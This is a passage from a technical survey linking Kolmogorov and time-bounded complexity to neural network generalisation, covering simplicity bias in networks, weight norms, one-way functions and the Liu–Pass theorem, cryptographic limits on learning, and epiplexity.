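A designer can give every layer the same weights, so that the network runs one block again and again. Describing the network then means describing that block once. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, work out the effect for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They consider a transformer that runs a program $z$ within a time limit $R_t$ and a memory limit $R_s$, both fixed in advance. If each layer has its own weights, their bound on the description length grows in proportion to both limits. Sharing the weights removes $R_t$ from the bound. Rounding the weights and fitting the length of the stored program bring the rest down to

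$$|z| + \log R_s,$$

plus a constant for the part of the network that runs the program.

Under $s$, a trillion layers with separate weights would take over a trillion bits to describe, but if the layers share weights, repeating them a trillion times adds no bits. This brings $s$ close to $K$, whereas $Kt$ would still add 40 bits for the repetitions.

Language models get a similar effect by writing out their reasoning. Each new token takes another pass through the same weights, and the text stores the intermediate results. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, cites proofs that this lets a transformer carry out any computation in principle. The extra steps need no extra weights, but they still take computing time in both training and use. A preference for short descriptions could therefore coexist with strong practical pressure towards speed.

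### Random networks and simple functions

The first experiments on this question used untrained networks. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis set a network's weights at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this many times. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with the length of its compressed description. This resembles the universal prior, with random weights in place of random programs. But the researchers could not change the strength of the effect much, so some other property might have explained why trained networks generalise.

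Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found a way to change it. They studied functions that take 7 bits and return one. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits specifies it, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions. They measured each function's complexity by Lempel–Ziv compression of its string.

Their networks had ten layers of 40 units. In networks of this type, drawing the random weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions. The team sampled $10^8$ random sets of weights, using distributions with widths from 1 to 8. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64.

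Networks that started at width 1 made far fewer errors on simple targets than those that started at width 8, but both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random from the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

The networks of width 8 still made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This preference for simplicity was too weak to stop complex functions from dominating, because the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. At width 1, the probability of each function falls with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grows, so all levels of complexity are roughly equally likely. In the journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) conclude that a preference of exactly this strength, together with structured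 data, is a key to the networks' success.

For each level of complexity, the team also multiplied the probability that random weights produce a function at that level by how well the best functions there fit the target. This product closely predicted the complexity of the functions that training found. Training therefore seems to preserve most of the preference already present in random weights.

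The same pattern appeared in image recognition. The team trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 small colour photographs, and those whose initial weights were drawn from a wider distribution made more errors. When the team made the digit task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the labels, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

This is good evidence that a preference for simple functions helps networks generalise, because Mingard and colleagues varied the preference itself. But it cannot show whether the preference is for short programs or fast ones. A lookup table with fewer than 400 gates can compute any function of 7 bits, so every function in the main experiment is fast. Lempel–Ziv compression would also rate 128 bits of pi as complex, even though a short program can compute pi.

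One theoretical result suggests that neural networks favour functions that small circuits can compute. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues about wide networks with random weights. It shows that a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A narrower network has fewer weights and does less computation, so this is a preference for functions that need little of either.

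### Training on the output of random programs

Another approach is to teach a network to predict as Solomonoff's method would. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network entirely on the output of random programs run with a time limit. The network had to predict how each sequence continued.

The ideal predictor for such data is the universal prior with a fixed time limit. Speed makes no difference among programs that finish within the limit, so training on the data encourages a preference for short ones. The network cannot test all candidate programs, so it has to learn quicker ways to recognise common patterns.

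The experiment tests what a network can learn to imitate, which may differ from what it favours before training. Ebtekar and colleagues add that no training set determines what a network does on new inputs. If the network also predicts unfamiliar sequences well, part of the explanation must lie in the network and how it learns.

### Weight size and circuit size

In a paper first posted in November 2025, Jacot tries to prove that a suitable kind of training would find small circuits. Networks work with real numbers, so Jacot asks how many gates a circuit needs to approximate a function to within an error $\varepsilon$. If this number grows like $\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$, then with $\gamma = 3$, for example, making the error ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many gates.

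When $\gamma$ is above 2, approximating a blend of many functions takes hardly more gates than approximating the functions themselves. One can estimate the blend by averaging about $1/\varepsilon^2$ functions sampled from it at random. Most of the samples can be crude approximations with few gates, so the few accurate ones account for most of the gates. This matters because training improves a function by small adjustments. Such adjustments can lead gradually from one function to another if the functions can be freely blended, but not if they are separate circuits. The rate at which language models improve with more data corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 18 or 19, far above 2.

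The theorem is about *residual networks*, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the previous one. Roughly, Jacot defines $R$ as the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, each multiplied by how strongly it affects the output. If $R$ is small, one can remove all but about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ of the connections and change the output by no more than $\varepsilon$. The remaining network translates into a small circuit. Conversely, one can turn a small circuit into a residual network with a small $R$.

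Translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimising $R$ might give a circuit of a million gates where 1,000 would do. Squaring the few million gates of the lookup table for $s$ gives about $10^{13}$. This guarantee is too loose to distinguish the table from the unrolled program, though the theorem is about rates of growth, not single strings.

Jacot also assumes that the function has no sudden jumps and that the network can be as large as necessary. The main limitation is that developers do not normally minimise $R$, and Jacot has not proved that ordinary training does so indirectly. The theorem therefore describes a possible preference for fast functions but does not show that networks have it.

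### Weight size and program length

In May 2026, Musat proved a sharper result about looped transformers. Developers commonly train networks with *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Musat asks how small the weights can be in a network that computes a given function $f$.

The weights must have a fixed precision. In the simplest case they can only be $-1$, 0 or 1, and the size of the whole set, its *norm*, can be measured by the number $N$ of non-zero weights. The smallest possible $N$ then satisfies

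$$N \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

One can describe a network by listing its $N$ non-zero weights. Each takes about $\log_2 N$ bits for its position and a few more for its value, so a program of around $N \log_2 N$ bits can run the network. Conversely, the positions of the non-zero weights in a large, mostly empty grid can encode any program, and a small additional part of the network can read the program from the grid and run it.

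For a function with a complexity of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the construction in the proof uses about 375,000 for the grid alone. The equivalence describes a limit that even fairly large programs are far from reaching.

The formula does not include running time. A looped transformer could store the 100-bit program for $s$ in very few weights beyond the fixed part, but it would need around a trillion passes to print $s$, and its working memory would grow by one symbol with each pass. The smallest norm therefore behaves like $K$, whereas Jacot's measure for networks without loops behaves like circuit size.

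Musat's theorem concerns only the best possible network. No algorithm can find that network in general, or even estimate its size closely, because doing so would give a close estimate of $K$, which the argument from the paradox rules out. Weight decay can at most find a network whose weights are fairly small.

Musat also asked whether random weights in a looped transformer favour short programs, and the partial answer is discouraging. Suppose all the weights are drawn independently from the same distribution and the network grows. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever outputs anything. The results of Mingard and colleagues for networks without loops may therefore not carry over to looped ones.

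### Whether training finds the short program

Shaw and colleagues chose a training objective that adds the number of bits needed to describe the network to the number needed to describe the correct answers, given the network's predictions. They prove that, for a suitable way of describing the weights, the minimum of this total comes within a constant of the best total that programs can achieve as the limits on time and memory grow. One version of the objective can be used with standard training methods.

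The experiment trained networks to compute the parity of strings, then tested them on longer strings, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For comparison, it also included a simple solution built by hand, using software that translates programs into network weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the network | Correct in training | Correct on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
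| Random | ordinary | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution has a description about 3,000 times shorter than that of the trained solution and scores much better on the new objective, but training from random weights did not find it. The same failure occurred when a two-layer network only had to copy its input. A short description required the weights to cluster around several values, but training settled on a single cluster.

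These are small tasks, and a better training method might succeed on them. But they show that training can fail to find a short solution even when one exists and has the best score. Theorems about the best possible network, such as Musat's, do not address this problem.

### Simple in which language?

In March 2026 Sterkenburg objected to explaining the success of neural networks by a preference for simplicity, because any predictor favours short descriptions in some language. Such a language can be built by giving shorter codewords to strings the predictor makes more probable, so that a string with probability 1/8 gets a codeword of 3 bits. Even a patternless jumble would count as simple in this language if the predictor gave it a high probability.

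One can just as easily present any computable predictor, and so any learning method, as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. For each one, one can design a universal machine on which only that predictor's program runs within some time limit.

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, show how this can happen in practice. They argue that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior. In their proof, the trained weights become part of the universal machine, so they add nothing to the length of any program. On a machine chosen beforehand, seven billion 16-bit weights would add 112 billion bits. Any other predictor could be built into the machine in the same way.

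The objection is weaker against the experiments of Mingard and colleagues. They used a standard compression measure, other measures gave similar results, and networks with a weaker preference for simplicity made more errors on simple targets. The result is not true by definition, because the experiments could have turned out differently. Sterkenburg accepts that the result may be significant, but denies that calling the measure a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior helps explain it.

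Musat's theorem partly answers the objection. The norm of the weights is defined without reference to any programming language, yet in the limit it matches $K$ on every universal machine fixed in advance, because the constant differences between machines become negligible. For a particular function of limited size, those constants can be as large as $K$ itself, so the objection still holds.

Jacot's measure also has a definite meaning, because replacing AND, OR and NOT with another complete set of gates changes circuit size by at most a constant factor. On this measure, any function that requires a very large circuit is complex, however short its program. Sterkenburg argues that researchers should be asking whether a preference for small circuits suits real data.

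### Does generalisation require universal induction?

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any predictor can be described as favouring simplicity, but argue that learning still needs a preference for short programs. Suppose a function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions that fit, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would guess 0, from the rule $f(x) = x$. But with arithmetic modulo 19, the rule

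$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

fits as well and gives 9. Past experience with other functions doesn't help without a further assumption, because learning from that experience is the same problem again.

They propose measuring program length on a universal machine that can access all the information already available to the learner, such as everything on the internet. A program can then call on an existing language or model with a short instruction, so the choice of language matters less. They prove that if another predictor has a lower total loss than Solomonoff's method on this machine, the difference is at most about the number of bits of information about the data that its code contains beyond what was already available. A predictor with 1,000 bits of the answers stored in its code could lower its loss by about 1,000 bits, but nobody could write that code without knowing the answers.

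This shows that the method is very hard to beat when computing power is unlimited. It does not show that every learner that generalises must resemble it, since a narrower preference also works wherever it fits the data. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that someone would then have to explain why it fits. They say the evidence that networks approximate universal induction is preliminary. For an untrained network, they say only that the available information may include common computing operations.

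The proof also ignores running time. The paper leaves the trade-off between computing time and data to other work, including research on epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. On the paper's machine, the 100-bit program for $s$ keeps its full weight although it takes a trillion steps, but an ordinary network without loops could never run it. Such a network can succeed only if the patterns in its data have fast programs as well as short ones, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that they do.

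## Time-bounded complexity and cryptography, from 2020

Some data may have a short, fast program that no learner can find in reasonable time. A pseudorandom string generated from a 128-bit seed is an example if secure generators exist, which nobody has proved. Most of cryptography depends on this assumption. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, showed that the assumption is equivalent to a statement about how hard it is to compute $K^t$, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within $t$ steps.

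### One-way functions and generators

A *one-way function* $f$ is quick to compute, but no quick algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of inputs. Formally, $f$ runs in polynomial time, and for every polynomial-time algorithm $A$, which may flip coins,

$$\Pr[\,f(A(f(x))) = f(x)\,] \le \mu(n),$$

where $x$ is a random string of $n$ bits and $\mu(n)$ eventually falls below $1/n^k$ for every $k$. Any input that gives the right output counts as a success. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since undoing it means factoring. Others come from discrete logarithms and from problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A large quantum computer could factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms quickly.

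A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast program that stretches a random seed into a longer string. No polynomial-time test can distinguish its outputs from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby proved that a generator can be built from any one-way function. Conversely, if generators exist, so do one-way functions.

Suppose a generator has 1,000 bits of code and turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits in $2^{30}$ steps, or about a second.

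| | Output of the generator | A million coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| $K^t$ for $t = 2^{30}$ | at most 1,128 | over 999,900, except with probability below $2^{-100}$ |
| Fast prediction of the next bit | hardly better than guessing | no better than guessing |
| Time to check every seed | $2^{158}$ steps, about $10^{31}$ years | the same |

The definition mentions only tests, but it also rules out predicting the next bit, because anyone who can do so has a test. Andrew Yao's argument for the converse, that a test yields a predictor, considers strings whose first $j$ bits come from the generator and whose remaining bits are coin flips. As $j$ goes from zero to a million, the string changes from pure coin flips to a real output. If a test accepts one kind of string 50 percentage points more often than the other, then replacing some single coin flip with the generator's bit must change its acceptance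 rate by at least 50 millionths of a percentage point. The test's result therefore carries a little information about that bit, which a predictor can use.

A fast algorithm for $K^t$ would reliably distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, since it would return at most 1,128 for the output and close to a million for coin flips. So if secure generators exist, no fast algorithm is right about every string, as Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai pointed out in 2000. Liu and Pass asked about algorithms that are right about *most* strings.

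### The Liu–Pass theorem

$K^t$ is *mildly hard on average* if there is a polynomial $p$ such that every polynomial-time algorithm gets $K^t$ wrong on at least a $1/p(n)$ fraction of the strings of length $n$, for all large $n$. The theorem is that, for every polynomial $t(n) \ge (1+\varepsilon)n$ with $\varepsilon > 0$, one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average.

The hardness has to be mild because a crude guess does well. So few strings are compressible that answering "a million" for every million-bit string is almost always right to within about 20 bits, apart from a constant. If one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can do much better than this kind of guess.

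To get a one-way function from the hardness of $K^t$, Liu and Pass use a function that takes a number $\ell$ and a string of $n+c$ bits, where the constant $c$ is large enough that every $n$-bit string has a program of at most $n+c$ bits. The function runs the first $\ell$ bits of the string as a program for $t(n)$ steps, then outputs $\ell$ and what the program printed. Inverting it on $(\ell, z)$ means finding an $\ell$-bit program that prints $z$ within $t(n)$ steps. Someone who could do this for every $\ell$ could find $K^t(z)$, which is the smallest $\ell$ for which such a program exists.

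However, an inverter only has to succeed on most outputs that the function produces from random inputs, and these are not spread evenly over all strings. The proof needs to show that no string is too rare. If $K^t(z) = w$, the function outputs $(w, z)$ with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{n+c}\cdot 2^{-w} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{(n+c)\,2^{c}}\cdot 2^{-n}.$$

For $n = 10^6$ and $c = 10$, this is about a billionth of the probability that coin flips would give $z$. An inverter that fails once in a trillion tries therefore leads to a wrong value of $K^t$ for at most about one string in a thousand. Mild hardness guarantees only that every inverter fails on a small but non-negligible share of outputs, but Yao had shown how to strengthen such a function by applying it to many independent inputs at once, so that an inverter has to succeed on all of them.

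In the 1980s, Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. It treats its input as a short program followed by data and runs the program on the data, so it computes each fast function on some of its inputs. Liu and Pass consider this construction artificial. By contrast, Soviet researchers were already asking in the 1960s whether an algorithm could compute $K^t$ for a large share of strings.

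The other half of the theorem starts from a one-way function, which can be used to build a generator. An algorithm that is right about $K^t$ for most strings could still be wrong about every output of the generator in the table, because those outputs are only a fraction $2^{-999{,}872}$ of all million-bit strings. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that stretches its seed only slightly and preserves nearly all the seed's randomness. Suppose its code is 1,000 bits long and it turns a million-bit seed into 1,002,000 bits.

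- Every output has a $K^t$ of at most 1,001,000.
- Fewer than one in $2^{500}$ of the strings of that length have a $K^t$ below 1,001,500.
- If different seeds give different outputs, the outputs are a fraction $2^{-2000}$ of all strings. An algorithm that errs on less than a tenth of that fraction is right about at least nine outputs in ten.

Such an algorithm would distinguish the outputs from coin flips, so no fast one exists. The fraction $2^{-2000}$ is about $1/n^{100}$, still one over a polynomial, so the theorem may guarantee very little at a particular length. Generators built from an arbitrary one-way function may lose too much randomness for this argument. Liu and Pass instead use a generator that works only if part of its seed is a correct guess of how many inputs share an output, which happens often enough for the proof.

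The condition on $t$ is needed only for this half, because the short program must have time to run the generator. A program can copy most of the seed unchanged and stretch only a small part of it, so slightly more than $n$ steps are enough. The half that builds a one-way function works for any polynomial $t$. Therefore, if $K^t$ is mildly hard for one polynomial limit, it is mildly hard for every polynomial limit from $1.01n$ upwards. This hardness also doesn't depend on the machine, although the value of $K^t$ for one string can depend heavily on both the limit and the machine.

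One-way functions can also be characterised without a time limit on $K$. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* cites a 2022 result by Rahul Ilango, Hanlin Ren and Rahul Santhanam that characterises them by how hard it is to approximate ordinary $K$ on strings that some fast process generates.

The Liu–Pass theorem covers private-key encryption and digital signatures, which exist if and only if one-way functions do, but not public-key encryption. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (Monroe, 2026) cites a characterisation by Marshall Ball and colleagues of the related task of agreeing on a secret key over a public channel, which uses an interactive problem. Some quantum cryptography might be possible even if one-way functions don't exist. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (Saberikamarposhti, 2026) characterises one basic tool of such cryptography by the hardness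 of a quantum version of $K^t$, though with a time limit of around $2^{n/2}$ instead of a polynomial.

### A hypothesis that no fast learner can find

The consequence for inference is clearest for *pseudorandom functions*, which can also be built from any one-way function. A 128-bit key selects a function that labels every input 0 or 1. Anyone with the key can compute the labels quickly, but without the key, no fast test can distinguish them from coin flips.

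A learner sees random inputs with their labels and has to predict the labels of new ones. About 9,300 examples contain enough information to do this. A key that gives the wrong label for more than 1% of inputs fits all the examples with probability below $0.99^{9300}$, or about $2^{-135}$. There are only $2^{128}$ keys, so the chance that any key this inaccurate fits is below 1%. Any key that fits the examples is almost certainly right at least 99% of the time.

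But no fast learner can find one. Goldberg and colleagues prove this by turning a learner into a test. The test gives the learner examples from an unknown function, has it predict the label of a new input and checks the answer. If the labels are coin flips, the learner is right half the time. A learner that was right 51% of the time on the pseudorandom function would therefore distinguish it from coin flips, which no fast test can do.

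Penalizing running time does not help here, because the program that generates the output is already fast. The million-bit output in the table has a 1,128-bit program that takes $2^{30}$ steps, so a predictor based on the speed prior $S_{Kt}$ would make at most about 1,158 errors on it, while every feasible predictor would make about half a million. The prior gives the right program plenty of weight, but nobody can compute the prior's predictions in time.

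This limits learners that must work for every function a small circuit can compute, with keys chosen at random. It does not conflict with the success of neural networks, which may only need to learn a much narrower range. It also does not show that natural data contain hidden keys.

### Learning if one-way functions do not exist

Impagliazzo and Levin had linked one-way functions directly to prediction in 1990. They considered *universal extrapolation*, in which an algorithm takes the beginning of a string that some fast random process produced and samples a continuation with the right probabilities. One-way functions exist if and only if no fast algorithm can do this for all such processes.

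In 2023, Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved a learning theorem for the case where one-way functions do not exist. Their argument uses a function that runs a random program for $t$ steps and returns the beginning of its output. If no function is one-way, a fast algorithm can invert this one, and can even sample almost uniformly from the inputs that produce the observed data. Each sampled input is a program that fits the data, drawn according to the time-limited universal prior, and running it further gives a prediction.

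The inverter is reliable only on typical outputs, so the running time again grows exponentially with the data's computational depth. A depth of 10 bits costs a factor of about 1,000, and a depth of 100 bits a factor of about $10^{30}$. The theorem therefore assumes that the program generating the data has a depth of at most about $\log n$. A program that some fast random process has itself selected almost always meets this condition. One that has the slow string $s$ stored inside it does not, even though it runs quickly. For sources that meet the condition, a polynomial-time learner can construct a program that generates nearly the same distribution. (The theorem rules out even functions that are one-way only at infinitely many input lengths.)

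In 2026 Hirahara and Nanashima removed the condition on depth by making the stronger assumption that a fast algorithm can find, for every string, a number between $K$ and $K^t$, up to a logarithmic term. Prediction then takes polynomial time for every fast source, but the proven data requirement is much larger than for Solomonoff's uncomputable method. To predict a source with a 1,000-bit program to within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90% of positions, Solomonoff's method needs about a million bits of data, while the fast method is proven to work with about $10^{14}$, apart from constants and logarithms. Whether a fast method could achieve this accuracy with a million bits is open.

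They also found a criterion for individual sources that requires no assumption about one-way functions. They cut the data into short blocks, with lengths proportional to $\log n$, and describe each block by a fast program that can read the earlier blocks. A fast predictor can reach a fixed accuracy if and only if the total length of these descriptions is, on average, close to the source's entropy.

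A generator's output fails this criterion although the whole string has a short, fast program. The earlier blocks determine the seed, but working it out from them would take too long. Including the seed in the description of a 100-bit block would take 128 bits, more than the block itself, so each block needs about 100 bits and the total is close to a million. A learner therefore needs the data to be compressible *in order*, which $K^t$ of the whole string does not measure. The resulting predictor is still slow. For an error of $\varepsilon$, its running time grows like $n$ to a power proportional to $1/\varepsilon$.

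### Predicting labels without predicting inputs

In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that sees a sequence of inputs and has to predict only their labels. It guesses each label and is then told the right one. The inputs may depend on one another in any way, as long as some unknown process generates them within a known polynomial time limit. They prove that a single algorithm can learn to label the inputs of every such process, with the share of mistakes shrinking to zero.

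The theorem assumes that a function fixed in advance determines the labels, so they do not depend on the learner's guesses. It also assumes that this function belongs to a known class with a constant *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "every number above some cutoff is positive", the dimension is 1. Finally, it assumes that the learner can call an oracle that takes any given examples and returns a function from the class that fits them. For the class of pseudorandom functions with 128-bit keys, this oracle would have to find the key. The theorem therefore does not contradict the cryptographic limits on learning.

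The algorithm imitates the unknown process by running random programs, as in a time-limited universal prior. Let $D$ measure, in bits, how far this simulator is from the real process. It is roughly the length of a fast program for the process. With $N$ simulated runs and a class of dimension $d$, the expected number of mistakes in $T$ rounds is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$d\log T + \frac{dT}{N} + dD + \frac{T\,D}{\log(1+N/T)}.$$

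The last term makes the result unusable in practice. If $D$ is 100 bits, reducing that term to one mistake in ten rounds takes about $2^{1000}$ simulated runs per round. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this trade-off is essentially the best possible with such a simulator.

A simulator that could continue from the inputs seen so far would give a much lower bound of about $\sqrt{dT(1+D)}$, or 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds for $d = 1$ and $D = 100$. If no function in the class fits perfectly, the bound would still hold for the number of mistakes beyond those made by the best function in the class. But if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can continue the universal simulator from the inputs seen so far. A fast method exists for specific processes, such as linear systems with random disturbances.

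### How hard it is to decide K^t and Kt

The problem of deciding whether $K^t(x) \le s$ is in NP, because a proposed program is quick to check. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. Researchers don't know whether the problem is NP-complete, or whether a fast algorithm for it would imply P = NP.

Levin's $Kt$ should be harder, since its programs may run for exponential time. Eric Allender and four colleagues proved in 2006 that recognising strings of high $Kt$ is complete for exponential time under reductions that use either polynomial-size circuits, which may differ for each input length, or algorithms that can guess. If ordinary polynomial-time reductions were enough, the time hierarchy theorem would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for $Kt$. With the known reductions, such an algorithm would give polynomial-size circuits for every exponential-time problem,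 which seems very unlikely but which nobody has ruled out.

Nicholas Brandt proved in 2024 that no deterministic algorithm can decide $Kt$ in linear time. The known method takes exponential time, and in October 2026 Goldberg and colleagues still listed as open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. The gap between these bounds is odd because proving that no such algorithm exists would not settle P versus NP. It would only imply that some exponential-time problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, which the time hierarchy theorem already shows.

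Researchers have proved stronger results for variants. Oliveira proved in 2019 that no fast algorithm exists for $\mathrm{rKt}$, whose programs use random bits. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, by Goldberg and colleagues, proves strong lower bounds for measures that allow nondeterministic programs.

### Average cases and worst cases

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical inputs, but P ≠ NP would only mean that some inputs are hard. No one knows how to derive hardness on typical inputs from hardness on some inputs, even for the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP. Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, each also has an algorithm that takes at most $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps on every input, though this bound is much weaker than a polynomial one.

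Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, show that closing the gap in the title is equivalent to a question about time limits. They use the public-coin measure $\mathrm{pK}^t$, with programs that can also call a solver for problems in the hierarchy. An algorithm must decide whether a string has a short program that runs within $t$ steps, but it may give any answer in borderline cases. In the *standard gap* problem, the borderline cases cover time limits from $t$ to a polynomial in $t$, such as $t^2$. In the *mild gap* problem, they cover only time limits from $t$ to $t$ plus a polynomial in the string's length, such as $t + n^2$.

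For a million-bit string and $t = 2^{40}$, the standard gap runs from 18 minutes to 38 million years, and the mild gap from 18 to about 35 minutes. If the fastest short program for such a string takes an hour, an algorithm for the standard gap may give either answer, but one for the mild gap must answer "no".

A fast algorithm for the standard gap exists if and only if the hierarchy is easy on average, and one for the mild gap exists if and only if the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. So proving that average-case easiness implies worst-case easiness amounts to proving that a fast algorithm for the standard gap would yield one for the mild gap. Goldberg and colleagues remove the time gap entirely for algorithms that only have to work on average. They also prove that, in the worst case, no argument can succeed if it would still work when every algorithm had access to the same arbitrary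 oracle, which rules out many familiar techniques.

Even a proof that typical NP problems are hard would not yield one-way functions. A one-way function lets someone create a hard problem together with its solution, by choosing $x$ and publishing $f(x)$, and hard problems might exist without any fast way to generate them with their solutions. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) mentions a possible route around both obstacles. If NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist if and only if approximating a certain version of Kolmogorov complexity for distributions is NP-hard.

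One-way functions can exist only if P differs from NP, which was still an open question when Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). Fortnow believes that they differ but does not expect to live to see a proof, whether by a human or a machine. The faster 3-SAT method of October 2026 does not affect the results on one-way functions, because they assume only that there is no polynomial-time inverter. A proof either way might change little in practice. An algorithm showing that P = NP could be too slow to run, and if P ≠ NP, existing solvers and neural networks could still handle most of the cases people care about.

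## How much structure a limited observer can extract, 2026

$K^t$ and $Kt$ measure how hard a string is to produce, but even when both are low, it can be infeasible for a learner to predict the string. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider the learner instead, asking how much of the data an observer with limited computing time can treat as structure and how much looks like noise.

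### A model and what it leaves over

Like sophistication, the new measure splits a description into a model and the noise that remains. The observer has a limit of $T$ steps. A model is a program $P$ that can do two things within this limit: draw samples from a probability distribution over strings, and calculate the probability of any given string. The data $X$ come from a random source, and the best model $P^*$ is the one that minimises

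$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the model's probabilities. The length of the best model, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the data's *epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity"). The second term for that model, $H_T(X)$, is the *time-bounded entropy*.

The table applies this to three sources of million-bit strings. The generator is the one described earlier, with 1,000 bits of code and a random 128-bit seed. The third source is an invented automaton that a 100-bit program runs for $2^{40}$ steps. A 5,000-bit list of the automaton's recurring patterns lets a much faster program predict about 40% of the information.

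| Source | Time limit | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zeros | $2^{30}$ | tens of bits | 0 |
| Generator | $2^{35}$ | a small constant | about a million |
| Generator | $2^{160}$ | about 1,000 | 128 |
| Automaton | $2^{25}$ | a small constant | about a million |
| Automaton | $2^{30}$ | 5,000 | 600,000 |
| Automaton | $2^{41}$ | 100 | 0 |

The total of the two quantities never increases as the time limit rises, but epiplexity alone can rise and then fall. The automaton's output looks like noise to an observer with little time. An observer with more time can find patterns worth learning, but one with enough time to run the rule no longer needs them.

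The generator counts as noise because calculating a string's probability is harder than sampling. Anyone can sample from it by choosing a seed, but calculating the probability of a given string means finding out whether some seed produces it, which takes about $2^{158}$ steps by brute force. Finzi and colleagues prove that no fast model does noticeably better than treating every string as equally likely. For any $j$, a model can assign a probability of $2^{-(n-j)}$ or more to at most $2^{n-j}$ strings of $n$ bits, so coin flips produce one of these with probability at most $2^{-j}$. The model itself is a fast test for such strings, so a secure generator must produce them almost as rarely. Summing over $j$ shows that the model saves at most about two bits on average, apart from a negligible term.

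The proof requires a random seed. If the source always used the same seed, a model could contain it, and the epiplexity would be about 1,128 bits, with no noise. Like $K^t$, the definition limits a model's running time but not the time spent finding the model.

Finzi and colleagues prove that data with high epiplexity exist, assuming that one-way functions do. They show that some sources of $n$-bit strings have an epiplexity of at least order $\log n$, which is about 20 bits for a million-bit string, ignoring constants. Their example is a pseudorandom function with a fixed key. A model can store the key, but no fast learner can find it. The theorem therefore shows that data can contain structure that such a learner could use but could not extract.

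### Three results that look different with limited time

Finzi and colleagues think three results of classical information theory give a misleading picture of learning. All three are correct for an observer with unlimited time.

By the standard measures, deterministic processing cannot add information. Applying a function $f$ never raises Shannon entropy (the average number of bits an ideal code needs for a random source), and the Kolmogorov complexity $K(f(x))$ is at most $K(x) + K(f)$ plus a constant. Yet AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from rules that fit in a few hundred bytes, and produced a network with tens of millions of parameters. For an observer with limited computing time, processing can add information, because a pseudorandom generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits of time-bounded entropy. The theorem behind this assumes that one-way functions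 exist and covers only noise, while the evidence that computation also creates structure is experimental.

Symmetry of information, under which the order of the data makes no difference, also fails for time-bounded entropy if there is a *one-way permutation*, a one-way function that gives every input a different output of the same length. Let $f$ be such a permutation, $X$ be $n$ coin flips and $Y = f(X)$. Each is uniform on its own and takes about $n$ bits. Given $X$, $Y$ is easy to calculate exactly. Given $Y$, suppose a fast model assigns probability $q$ to the correct $X$. Sampling once from this model would invert $f$ with probability $q$, so $q$ must be negligible on average. Time-bounded entropy is therefore higher when $Y$ comes first, and as $n$ grows the gap exceeds any fixed multiple of $\log n$. So a fast model that accurately predicts $Y$ from $X$ must violate Bayes' rule.

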